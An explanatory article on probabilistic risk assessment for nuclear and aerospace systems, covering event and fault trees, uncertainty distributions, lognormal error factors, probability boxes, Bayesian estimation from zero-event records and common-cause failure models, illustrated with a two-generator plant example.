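# Probabilistic risk assessment for AI and other high-stakes technologies: how uncertainty distributions are built and presented to decision makers

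## What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex technical system is to fail badly, and how much harm the failure would do. Engineers first developed it for nuclear power plants. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1967 proposal and to the first comprehensive study of reactor accidents, which the US government published in 1975. Some engineers call PRA probabilistic safety assessment or quantitative risk assessment.

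The method has since spread to other systems whose worst accidents are too rare for analysts to learn their frequency from experience. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Apostolakis lists the International Space Station and plants that dispose of chemical agents alongside nuclear reactors. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a short public guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts can also apply the method to storage casks for spent nuclear fuel and to the geology of a site for permanent waste storage. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

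### Three questions

Most of the field starts from the definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which argued that anyone who analyses a risk is answering three questions: which accidents could happen, how probable each of them is, and how much harm each would do. The three answers for one scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the set of triplets for all the scenarios. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) adds that the analyst should begin by writing down the scenario in which everything goes to plan, because each accident is a departure from it.

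A shorter, older definition that is still common equates risk with probability multiplied by consequence, which gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick considered this misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected loss as the certain death of one person, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. Siu and colleagues offer one defense of the product, that a single figure is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal, but they concede that it carries less information than the triplets.

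### Event trees and a small example

The list of scenarios starts with initiating events, the first disturbances in accident sequences. For a reactor, these include a break in the cooling circuit, a fault that forces a shutdown without a break, and outside shocks such as earthquakes. Analysts find them by checking operating records and earlier assessments and by asking experts, according to the NRC's *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), a training course for the regulator's staff. For each initiating event, they then draw an event tree, a diagram that follows the event through the safeguards in roughly the order the plant would need them. The path splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure.

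Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.1 times per year, or once a decade on average. It has two backup generators, and each fails with probability 0.01 when the operators need it. One working generator is enough to keep the plant safe. If both fail, an accident follows. The event tree has three paths:

- Generator A works: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 times per year.
- Generator A fails and generator B works: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 times per year.
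- Both fail: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times per year, or once in 100,000 years on average.

The three frequencies add up to 0.1 because every loss of power ends in one of these ways. The last line is correct only if the generators fail independently. In general, the analyst multiplies by the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*, and a shared cause, such as a flood in the room that houses both, can raise that probability far above 0.01. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The figure of 0.00001 is also a point estimate, a single number computed from other single numbers, with no indication of how wrong it might be.

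A reactor assessment works the same way, but with thousands of accident sequences. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in the same kind of damage. They also have to decide what counts as success for each safeguard, such as how many pumps are enough to keep the core covered after a small leak. According to the NRC's course, this decision can itself be a source of uncertainty.

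### Fault trees and cut sets

An event tree needs a failure probability for every safeguard. For a simple part, the analyst may take it from maintenance records. For a system with many parts, the analyst usually builds a fault tree, which works backward from the failure of the system to the smaller failures that could cause it. Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs. For example, a generator fails if it has no fuel or if its starter battery is flat. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, which is how analysts represent redundancy. In the example above, an AND gate connects the failures of A and B to the loss of all backup power.

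Software then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to bring the system down, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure.

The NRC's course illustrates this with an emergency cooling system. Water flows from a tank through a manual valve, then through either of two parallel lines, each with a pump and a check valve, and then through any one of three parallel motor-operated valves. The system has seven minimal cut sets. Two are single failures, one of the tank and one of the manual valve. Four pair a failed pump or check valve in one line with a failed pump or check valve in the other. The last is the failure of all three motor-operated valves.

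The course gives a failure probability for each part and leaves students to calculate the system's. If all the parts fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 0.00015 per demand. About two thirds of that comes from the two pumps failing together (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), and nearly all the rest from the manual valve (0.00005). A single pump is 200 times more likely to fail than the valve, but only the pump has a spare, so the pair of pumps is only twice as likely as the valve to cause the system to fail. Knowing where a design is weak is often as useful to an engineer as knowing the total.

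### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

People who work on risk use its basic terms inconsistently, so the distinctions below matter more than the labels. When the Society for Risk Analysis (2020) prepared its glossary, it concluded that agreement on one set of definitions is not realistic. Fyffe (2026) still described disagreement over terms among nuclear safety specialists.

A *frequency* is the average number of times an event occurs per unit of time, for example per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It can be larger than one. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a fact about the world that someone could in principle measure by running the system repeatedly. A *probability* lies between 0 and 1, and in their usage it measures a state of knowledge. They define it using a lottery in which a person draws blindfolded from a basket of 1,000 mixed coupons, numbered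 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence that person has that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. The same scale then applies to events that happen only once.

If an event occurs at a constant frequency *f*, and one occurrence does not affect the next, the probability of at least one occurrence in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ft*). For the loss of power in the example, this is about 9.5% in one year and 63% in ten years, so an event that happens once a decade on average may not happen in a given decade. For the accident, the probability over a 40-year operating life is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. The probability of at least one accident is higher across a fleet of plants. In an example from the NRC's course, 100 plants each suffer core damage (severe damage to the reactor fuel) with a frequency of 0.0001 per year, and the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years is 33%.

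This example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even an engineer who knew for certain that the plant loses power 0.1 times per year could not say in which years it will happen. More study of the frequency cannot remove this *chance variation*, which the technical literature calls aleatory uncertainty. There is also *knowledge uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, because engineers don't know that the frequency is exactly 0.1 or that each generator fails once in 100 demands. The true figures might be half as large or three times as large, and more records or tests would narrow the range.

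In an example from Siu and colleagues, the number of times a pump will fail in a series of trials is subject to chance variation, while its underlying failure rate is subject to knowledge uncertainty. They add that where to draw the line between the two is a modelling decision. If the generators start badly in cold weather, for instance, an analyst who leaves out temperature will treat a winter failure as chance, while one who includes it will treat the same failure as partly predictable with better information.

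Analysts express knowledge uncertainty by replacing the single figure for a frequency with a probability distribution over its possible values. The National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) describes a PRA in five steps. In the last step, the analyst carries the uncertainty in the inputs through the trees to obtain a distribution for the frequency of each kind of damage.

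### The exceedance curve

A list of thousands of triplets is hard to read, so analysts usually condense it into an exceedance curve, which shows how often harm of at least a given size occurs. Kaplan and Garrick call it the risk curve. To construct it, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most harmful and keeps a running total of their frequencies, starting with the most harmful. The table shows this calculation for the two-generator plant, with invented losses.

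| Path | Frequency per year | Loss | Frequency of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.099 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| A fails, B works | 0.00099 | $10 million | 0.001 |
| Both fail | 0.00001 | $10 billion | 0.00001 |

The points form a staircase when plotted with the loss on the horizontal axis and the last column on the vertical. Analysts usually smooth it into a curve because each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. Both axes are normally logarithmic because the figures span many powers of ten.

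An expected loss doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Multiplying each frequency in the table by its loss and adding the results gives an average loss of $208,900 per year, almost half of which comes from an accident that happens once in 100,000 years. A second plant that spent exactly $208,900 every year on routine repairs, and could never have a disaster, would have the same expected loss but a very different curve. The people who live next door would care which of the two plants was there, even if a wealthy owner might not.

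Two curves can cross when one design has more small accidents and the other has more large ones, and then neither design is simply riskier. Analysts can still rank the designs by weighting each level of harm and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this discards a great deal of information. Choosing the weights is also a value judgement that engineering analysis cannot settle.

Some harms have to be measured on more than one scale. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table of probabilities for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, arranged by the number of people exposed and the dose they receive. The probability that at least one person receives the smallest dose listed is about 1 in 85,000 per shipment. For a dose a million times larger, it is about 1 in 590,000.

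### Why not count accidents instead?

Dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation is not a good substitute for the trees when disasters are rare, even if a plant type has operated for decades. If 100 plants like the one in the example each operate for 40 years, and accidents occur 0.00001 times per plant-year, the chance of no accidents is 96%. If the design is ten times more dangerous, the chance is still 67%, so a clean record would barely help a regulator tell the two designs apart.

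Counts of real accidents have the same problem, along with others. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, several researchers estimated the frequency of core damage from the worldwide accident record. Siu and colleagues collected the results, which range from about 0.0001 to 0.002 per reactor-year, a factor of 20. The estimate depends heavily on which events and reactors a researcher includes, and on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. US reactors of the ordinary water-cooled type have had one such accident, Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues use this record to derive a range of 0.00001 to 0.0008 per reactor-year, with a 5% chance that the true frequency is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

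Siu and colleagues also object that a count treats all plants as identical and unchanging, when designs and sites differ and owners have modified many plants because of past accidents. The point is fair, though they work for an agency that relies on PRA and wrote their report to answer critics of PRA. The operators' own assessments for 61 US reactors give core damage frequencies of roughly 0.000004 to 0.0001 per reactor-year, mostly well below the frequencies derived from worldwide counts. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap like this is a good reason for analysts to re-examine their models.

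Unlike a count of accidents, a PRA covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded to this criticism by proposing an extra category, "other", for everything the analysts had missed. The evidence about how often accidents in this category occur is that none has happened yet. This is the same clean record as before, and it is very weak evidence about events with a frequency of 0.00001 per year.

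### What the decision maker sees

The person who has to approve a plant or a launch receives a curve, or quite often one number, which in the example would be 0.00001 per year. The number does not show the decision to treat the generators as independent, the choice of records behind the 0.01, or the initiating events that the analyst left off the list. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the NRC's manual on the technique, acknowledge that analysts choose where the system ends and how finely to divide it, and that both choices depend partly on money, time and staff. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical information must arrive at the same curves, which would make the result independent of whoever did the work. Both statements can be true, but two real teams seldom have identical information or draw the same boundaries. An official who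 sees only the final curve cannot tell how much of its shape comes from the evidence and how much from the analyst's choices, and so cannot tell whether it should be treated as the neutral view of experts.

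## What a distribution over an accident frequency means

Suppose the analyst of the two-generator plant replaces the single figure of 0.00001 accidents per year with a distribution that has a median of 0.00001 and a 95th percentile of 0.0001. The analyst is now claiming 50% confidence that the plant's true accident frequency is below 0.00001 per year, and 95% confidence that it is below 0.0001. The true frequency is a single fixed number, the average over millions of years of running the same plant unchanged. The distance between the percentiles reflects the analyst's uncertainty about that number.

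A 95th percentile of 0.0001 means that the analysts are 95% sure the accident frequency is below 0.0001 per year. It does not mean that the frequency stays below 0.0001 in 95 years out of 100, because the frequency does not vary from year to year. It also does not mean that 95% of similar plants are below 0.0001. Kaplan and Garrick describe the differences between plants with a separate curve, which they use as a starting point for estimating the frequency at one plant.

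The distribution describes somebody's knowledge, not a property of the machine. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said that there was no risk in reaching inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, an engineer who reads the generators' maintenance records may revise the distribution even though the generators have not changed.

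### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick call their framework "probability of frequency" and explain it with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The share of heads in 10,000 future tosses is unknown, so a prediction of it is a curve over the possible shares. The mean of that curve gives the probability of heads on the next toss, but the curve can't be recovered from its mean. For example, a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails has a 50% probability of landing heads on the next toss, the same as a fair coin. Over 10,000 tosses, though, the fair coin lands heads about half the time, while the trick coin lands heads either every time or never.

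People often ask how confident an analyst is in a risk curve, and the framework also makes sense of this question. If the curve already expresses confidence, the question seems to ask how confident the analyst is in their own confidence. Philosophers call a probability assigned to a probability a second-order probability, and it could be assigned a probability in turn, and so on. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this regress by assigning probabilities to frequencies, so that only the probabilities describe a state of mind. Risk then becomes a family of exceedance curves, one for each level of confidence. For any size of loss, the analyst is 90% confident that losses at least that large occur no more often than the 90% curve shows.

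This works best where a situation repeats. Kaplan assigns a plain probability to a "one shot" event such as a mission to Mars, and uses the probability of frequency where the situation repeats or an analyst can imagine repeating it. Imagining the repetition takes some judgement, because the analyst has to decide whether the operators, the maintenance budget and the climate all stay the same over those millions of years.

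Apostolakis defended a similar view in a 1990 *Science* article on the concept of probability in safety assessments. He separated a model of the world, which includes chance variation, from the analyst's state of knowledge about the model's parameters and assumptions. He argued that the subjective theory of probability is the right framework for both because it lets analysts combine expert opinion with test results and operating records. On this account, the distribution should include doubt about whether the two generators fail independently as well as doubt about the 0.01.

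### The lognormal distribution and its mean

Analysts often give a frequency a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace analysts by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, recommends the lognormal for failure rates because it excludes negative values and has a long tail on the high side. Two numbers define the distribution, usually the median and the error factor. The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, and it would equal 1 if the frequency were known with certainty. Dividing the median by the 5th percentile gives the same ratio.

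The mean follows from these two numbers. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm, σ, is

σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

and the mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

For an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. For an error factor of 100, σ doubles to 2.80. The formula squares σ, so the exponent quadruples and the mean is about 50 times the median.

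| | Error factor 10 | Error factor 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile, per year | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Median, per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 95th percentile, per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Mean, per year | 0.000027 | 0.0005 |
| Confidence that the true frequency is below the mean | 76% | 92% |
| Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of the distribution | 40% | 88% |

Greater uncertainty raises the mean because the error factor multiplies and divides the middle value by the same amount, while the mean is calculated by adding. Suppose the middle value is 0.00001, and the frequency is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 0.000001 and 0.0001 is about 0.00005, five times the middle value. If the factor is 100 in each direction, the average is about 0.0005, or fifty times the middle value. The low value can never be more than 0.00001 below the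 middle value, because a frequency cannot be negative, but the high value has no such limit.

The mean therefore depends most on the upper tail, the part of the distribution with the least evidence behind it. With an error factor of 100, almost a tenth of the mean comes from frequencies above one accident per year, which ten years of operation without an accident would practically rule out. An analyst who chooses the lognormal for convenience is also making a claim about that tail, perhaps without noticing.

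The rule that ignorance raises the mean also depends on the analyst holding the median fixed. Britton and colleagues take a supplier's estimate of 50 failures per million hours and widen the error factor from 3 to 9. If the 50 is the median, the mean rises from 62 to 122. If the 50 is the mean, it stays at 50 and the median falls from 40 to 20, so more uncertainty makes the part look more reliable. They report that aerospace analysts typically fix the mean, often without a strong reason, and they recommend fixing the median. In a hypothetical comparison between a proven design with no backup and a redundant design with less reliable parts, the safer option depended on whether the analyst treated the estimates as means or medians, which Britton and colleagues call a subjective choice.

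### Does the spread matter for a single decision?

An official making one decision about one plant may need only the mean of the distribution. The chance of an accident in the coming year is very nearly the mean frequency, or about 1 in 37,500 when the error factor is 10. An insurer covering the plant for that year would expect to pay out the same amount if engineers knew the frequency to be exactly 0.000027 per year.

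The spread of the distribution matters when decision makers could learn more before deciding. Suppose that an accident costs $10 billion, and that an upgrade costing $200,000 per year would prevent it. At the mean frequency, the expected loss is about $266,000 per year, so the upgrade is worth buying. Further study is worth nothing if engineers know that frequency exactly. But if they have a lognormal distribution with the same mean and an error factor of 10, there is a 69% chance that the true frequency is below 0.00002 per year, too low for the upgrade to be worth its cost. A study that revealed the true frequency would save about $89,000 per year on average, an amount you can't calculate from the mean alone.

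The spread also determines how much operating experience should change the engineers' estimate. Suppose they think the frequency is equally likely to be 0.000001 or 0.0001 per plant-year, which gives a mean of about 0.00005. If plants of this design run for 10,000 plant-years without an accident, the mean falls to about 0.00003. If there is one accident in that time, it rises to about 0.0001. Engineers who were certain of 0.00005 would keep that figure in either case.

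A government responsible for many plants has a further reason to ask for the spread. If 100 plants of this design run for 40 years, the expected number of accidents is about 0.2, whether the frequency is known to be 0.00005 or is equally likely to be 0.000001 or 0.0001. But all the plants share the same unknown frequency, so if it is higher than expected, it is higher at every plant. This uncertainty raises the chance of two or more accidents from 1.8% to 3.1%, and the chance of three or more from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

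Slides in IRGC's *CRAG Symposium* (2018), from a meeting on risk governance, add the case where errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other. For example, if each unit of emergency supplies that runs short causes nine times the loss of a unit left over, stocking the 90th percentile of what might be needed minimizes the average loss. The slides also argue that stating uncertainty explicitly helps decision makers judge the advice they receive, partly by showing how far experts agree.

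### Complete ignorance and the uniform distribution

These replies show that a distribution is more useful than its mean, but they depend on the analyst knowing enough to draw one. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya write in *Whereof one cannot speak* that one of the major criticisms of PRA is that suitable input distributions are often lacking. An analyst with almost no evidence still has to enter a distribution, and usually chooses a uniform one, in which every value in a range is equally likely.

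Suppose an accident happens at a plant only if ten independent safeguards all fail, and an analyst has no idea how reliable any of them is. Each failure probability could be anything between 0 and 1, so the probability that all ten fail could be too, and the analyst cannot narrow it down for the official deciding whether to approve the plant. Now suppose the analyst gives each failure probability a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which has a mean of 0.5. If the analyst also treats the ten unknown probabilities as unrelated, the mean probability that all the safeguards fail is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,000. The official might well approve the plant on that figure, although nobody has examined a single safeguard. If the analyst instead assumes that all ten safeguards share one unknown failure probability, still uniform between 0 and 1, the mean is 1 in 11.

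A uniform distribution also depends on the scale the analyst uses. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's box factory puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nobody knows anything else about them. The probability that the next cube has a side under half a metre is 1/2 if every side length is equally likely, 1/4 if every face area is equally likely, and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely. An analyst who knows nothing about an accident frequency faces the same problem, because a uniform distribution over the frequency is not uniform over the average time between accidents.

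Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, put a simple version of the problem to an email list for risk analysts. He asked for the product of two quantities, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about either. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied gave only the range, 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third recommended a probabilistic method, usually with uniform distributions for both quantities. That method makes values near the middle of the range much more likely than values near the ends, although nothing in the question supports this. For example, it gives products above 0.18, the top seventh of the range, a probability of less than 3%.

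Ferson concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single fixed number. The objection is stronger for a quantity that varies, such as the dose of a chemical that different people receive, because high values may occur far more often than the calculation implies. Kaplan and Garrick define an accident frequency as a single fixed number, so this part of the argument is weaker against them. The example of the ten safeguards is harder to answer, because each failure probability in it is also a fixed number.

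Analysts can know just as little about how quantities are related. In another of Ferson's problems, the analyst knows the distributions of two quantities exactly, but not whether they tend to be high together. If they are independent, their product exceeds a given limit 6.5% of the time. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere between zero and 25%. Software for these calculations usually treats quantities as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise.

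### Bounds in place of a single distribution

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argue that analysts should not handle ignorance with the methods they use for variability. The common approach is a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws a possible value for each unknown frequency, and the inner loop simulates chance events at those frequencies. This separates ignorance from variability, but the outer loop still needs a distribution to draw from, and Ferson and Ginzburg object that choosing one often requires unjustified assumptions.

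One alternative is the probability box, or p-box, which consists of two cumulative curves. A cumulative curve gives, for each frequency, the analyst's confidence that the true value is at or below it. The analyst claims only that the right curve lies between the two. Suppose the analyst of the two-generator plant assumes a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.00001 but can only narrow the error factor to between 10 and 100. The chance that the true frequency exceeds 0.0001 is then between 5% and 21%, and the mean is between 0.000027 and 0.0005. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes a plain range and an exact distribution as special cases of a p-box. An analyst can therefore report "somewhere between 0 and 1" and "uniform between 0 and 1" as different boxes.

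Dempster-Shafer methods produce similar bounds by assigning probabilities to ranges of values, which may overlap. For example, the analyst might put 50% on the range from 0.000001 to 0.00001 because of test results, 30% on 0.000005 to 0.0001 because of records from other plants, and the remaining 20% on 0.000001 to 0.001 because the frequency could be anywhere in that range. The probability that the frequency is below 0.00005 then has a lower bound, called *belief*, of 50%, because only the first range lies entirely below that value. Its upper bound, called *plausibility*, is 100%, because all three ranges include lower values. Repeating this calculation for every frequency produces the two curves of a p-box. The p-box omits some detail, because different sets of ranges can produce the same box.

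Philosophers and statisticians study the more general idea of imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, like the opinions of a committee. The lowest and highest probabilities that these functions give an event are its lower and upper probabilities. Ferson and colleagues use a betting interpretation from the statistician Peter Walley, in which the lower probability is the most that someone would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. Someone with a lower probability of 10% and an upper probability of 80% would buy the ticket for less than 10 cents, sell it for more than 80, and might do neither at prices in between.

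Some of the support for this view comes from how people choose. The economist Daniel Ellsberg published an example in 1961 in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Both preferences make sense if the person thinks the probability of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and dislikes betting on unknown odds. An official who prefers a well-tested reactor to a novel one with the same mean accident frequency may be reasoning in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that these preferences are less common than people usually suppose. It also reports a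 rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence should update, see no need for these newer theories. Kaplan found nothing deficient in the traditional ideas, and so nothing for newer theories to fix. On this view, an analyst who knows little should draw a wide probability curve, which will narrow as evidence comes in.

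*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argued that imprecise probabilities give bad guidance for action. Suppose a person's probability for rain tomorrow is the whole interval from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not, and immediately afterward a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. The person knows in advance that both bets will be offered. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a precise probability never makes this mistake, because the first bet is attractive at any probability below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%. For the person with the interval, each bet is good at one end and bad at the other, and the most natural rules for imprecise probabilities permit refusing both. The person could use the midpoint of the interval, 45%,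 but would then bet like someone with a precise probability of 45%, and the interval would serve no purpose.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler found that at least one version of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, but not all do. The problem seems manageable for a regulator, because an official who knows that two proposals are coming can consider them together. But Elga is right that an interval does not determine what to do. If a plant's accident frequency could be on either side of a safety limit, someone still has to supply a rule for deciding.

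Another objection is that if a person starts with every possible opinion about a frequency, the range may never narrow, because it includes opinions that no amount of evidence would change. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids the problem. Even so, complete ignorance is a poor starting point for an analyst who hopes to learn from operating records.

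Even if Elga's critics are wrong, his conclusion would not make one analyst's distribution the neutral view of experts. Elga requires each perfectly rational person to have precise probabilities, but allows that two such people might have different ones given the same evidence. Kaplan and Garrick do rule this out, but their position is much harder to apply when the evidence does not determine an error factor. Suppose a regulator rejects plants with a mean accident frequency above 0.0001 per year, and the two-generator plant has a median of 0.00001. The plant passes easily if the analyst chooses an error factor of 10, but its mean is five times the limit if the analyst chooses 100. An official who saw the p-box covering both distributions would know that the approval depended on that choice.

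## How analysts build distributions from data and models

In a real assessment, analysts calculate the error factor from the distributions they assign to the inputs. *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bohn, Wheeler and Parry, 1988), a review for a PRA of the LaSalle nuclear plant, divides the work into describing the uncertainty in the inputs, carrying it through the system models, and finding the inputs that contribute most of it. All three steps involve choices, and the two-generator plant is simple enough to show how each choice affects the result.

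### From records to inputs

The analyst must first define the scenario precisely enough to count its occurrences. If "loss of outside power" included interruptions of a few seconds, its frequency would be well above 0.1 per year, but most of the events would be harmless.

Analysts next estimate the failure probabilities. Suppose that generators of this type had 10 failures in 1,000 attempts to start them, which gives the figure of 0.01. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) points out that maintenance records don't always show whether a fault would have stopped the equipment from doing its job. If engineers decide that three of the ten failures were slow starts that would still have supplied power in time, the estimate falls to 0.007. The accident frequency depends on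 the square of this number, so it falls by about half, to 0.0000049 per year.

Few plants have had enough failures for analysts to estimate failure rates from that plant's records alone. According to Bohn and colleagues, analysts usually have to merge records from several plants and group parts that are similar but not identical. Often they also have to estimate how many times the equipment started or how long it ran. The plants differ in age, climate and maintenance, and analysts commonly treat the spread between them as uncertainty about the plant under study. The 1975 study of reactor accidents plotted valve failure rates from ten sources and fitted a lognormal distribution to them. Using the spread this way is reasonable if the plant resembles the others, and its own records can then narrow the distribution.

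The analyst also chooses the shape of the distribution. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, which supplies inputs for the NRC's plant models, uses beta distributions for failures on demand and gamma distributions for rates. A beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, as a probability must, while a lognormal has no upper limit. If the analyst wants a mean of 0.01 and a 95th percentile of about 0.03 for the generators, a lognormal with an error factor of 5 fits, and so does a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99. Their 99th percentiles differ, at 0.060 for the lognormal and 0.045 for the beta. An analyst could not choose between these tails from a record of ten failures in 1,000 starts.

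### Estimating a frequency from no events

Suppose also that both generators are in a low room beside a river, and that a large enough flood would cut the outside supply and disable them both. Zio (2025) classes floods, fires and earthquakes as common-cause initiating events, because they can start an accident and disable the safeguards against it. No such flood has occurred in 500 plant-years at this plant and others like it. Dividing zero by 500 gives an implausible frequency of zero.

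Bayesian estimation avoids this answer. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about the frequency *f* before seeing the record. They multiply its height at each value of *f* by the probability of the record at that value, then rescale the result to a total probability of 1 to get the posterior distribution. If floods occur independently at a constant frequency, the probability of no floods in 500 years is e^(−500*f*). That is 61% if *f* is 0.001 and less than 1% if *f* is 0.01, so the record makes high frequencies implausible.

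An analyst with no other information might choose a flat, or uniform, prior. Many choose the Jeffreys prior instead, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose height is proportional to 1/√*f*. It puts relatively more weight on low frequencies. After *n* events in *T* years, the posterior means are

flat prior: (*n* + 1) ÷ *T*

Jeffreys prior: (*n* + 0.5) ÷ *T*

For no events in 500 years, the results are:

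| Flood frequency per year | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00045 | 0.0014 |
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0038 | 0.0060 |

The flat prior gives twice the mean and three times the median of the Jeffreys prior from the same evidence. With ten floods in 500 years, the means would be 0.021 and 0.022, so the choice of prior would hardly matter. The Jeffreys prior adds no information about the river, but it has one clear mathematical advantage. The same rule leads to equivalent answers whether the analyst works with the frequency of floods or the average time between them. A flat prior lacks this property, for the same reason as in the box factory puzzle.

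Classical statistics uses no prior. The 95% upper confidence limit, here 0.006 per year, is the frequency at which a record with no events would have had a 5% chance of occurring. It matches the 95th percentile from the flat prior, but Bohn and colleagues stress that confidence limits are not percentiles of any distribution, which makes them harder to combine with the uncertainty in other inputs.

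Atwood (2014) describes both upper confidence limits and such uninformative priors as pessimistic ways of handling a record with no failures. Data from similar equipment often give a more accurate distribution. Engineers can also build a prior around a mean they have reason to expect, or split the event into parts that do have data. For example, suppose the river has reached the plant's flood barrier five times in 500 years, and engineers judge that the barrier would fail in one such flood out of 50. The flood frequency is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per year, a fifth of the Jeffreys mean. At this frequency, a record with no failures has a 90% chance, so the estimate is consistent with the record, though it depends on the engineers being right about the barrier.

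### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

So far, the example has treated the generators' failures as independent, except in the flood. Analysts add the other dependences they can identify to the trees. If both generators draw on one fuel tank, for instance, analysts include the tank's failure as a basic failure that disables both. But a technician can make the same mistake on both machines, or both can contain parts from the same bad batch. Listing all such possibilities would be impractical, so analysts estimate their combined effect.

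The simplest method is the beta-factor model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables every part in the group. If each generator fails with probability *q*, the probability that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

The first term is the probability of two separate failures, and the second is the probability of a shared one. With *q* = 0.01 and β = 10%, the terms are 0.000081 and 0.001. Multiplying their sum by 0.1 losses of power per year gives an accident frequency of about 0.00011 per year, eleven times the original figure. Shared causes account for more than 90% of the new frequency.

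Dependent failures also limit how much a spare generator reduces risk. If failures were independent, a third generator would reduce the accident frequency a hundredfold, to 0.0000001 per year. With a beta factor of 10%, a third generator reduces the frequency only from 0.000108 to 0.0001. Zio's defenses against dependent failures include using equipment from different manufacturers or equipment that works on different physical principles. If replacing one of the two generators with a different make halved the beta factor, the accident frequency would fall to about 0.00006, a much larger reduction than a third identical generator would bring.

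The beta-factor model is crude for larger groups because in it a shared cause disables either every part or none. The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models also include shared causes that disable only some parts, such as two generators out of four. Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* reports that US nuclear assessments mostly use these two models. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* publishes values for both, using 15 years of failure reports to keep the data recent while still having enough of it.

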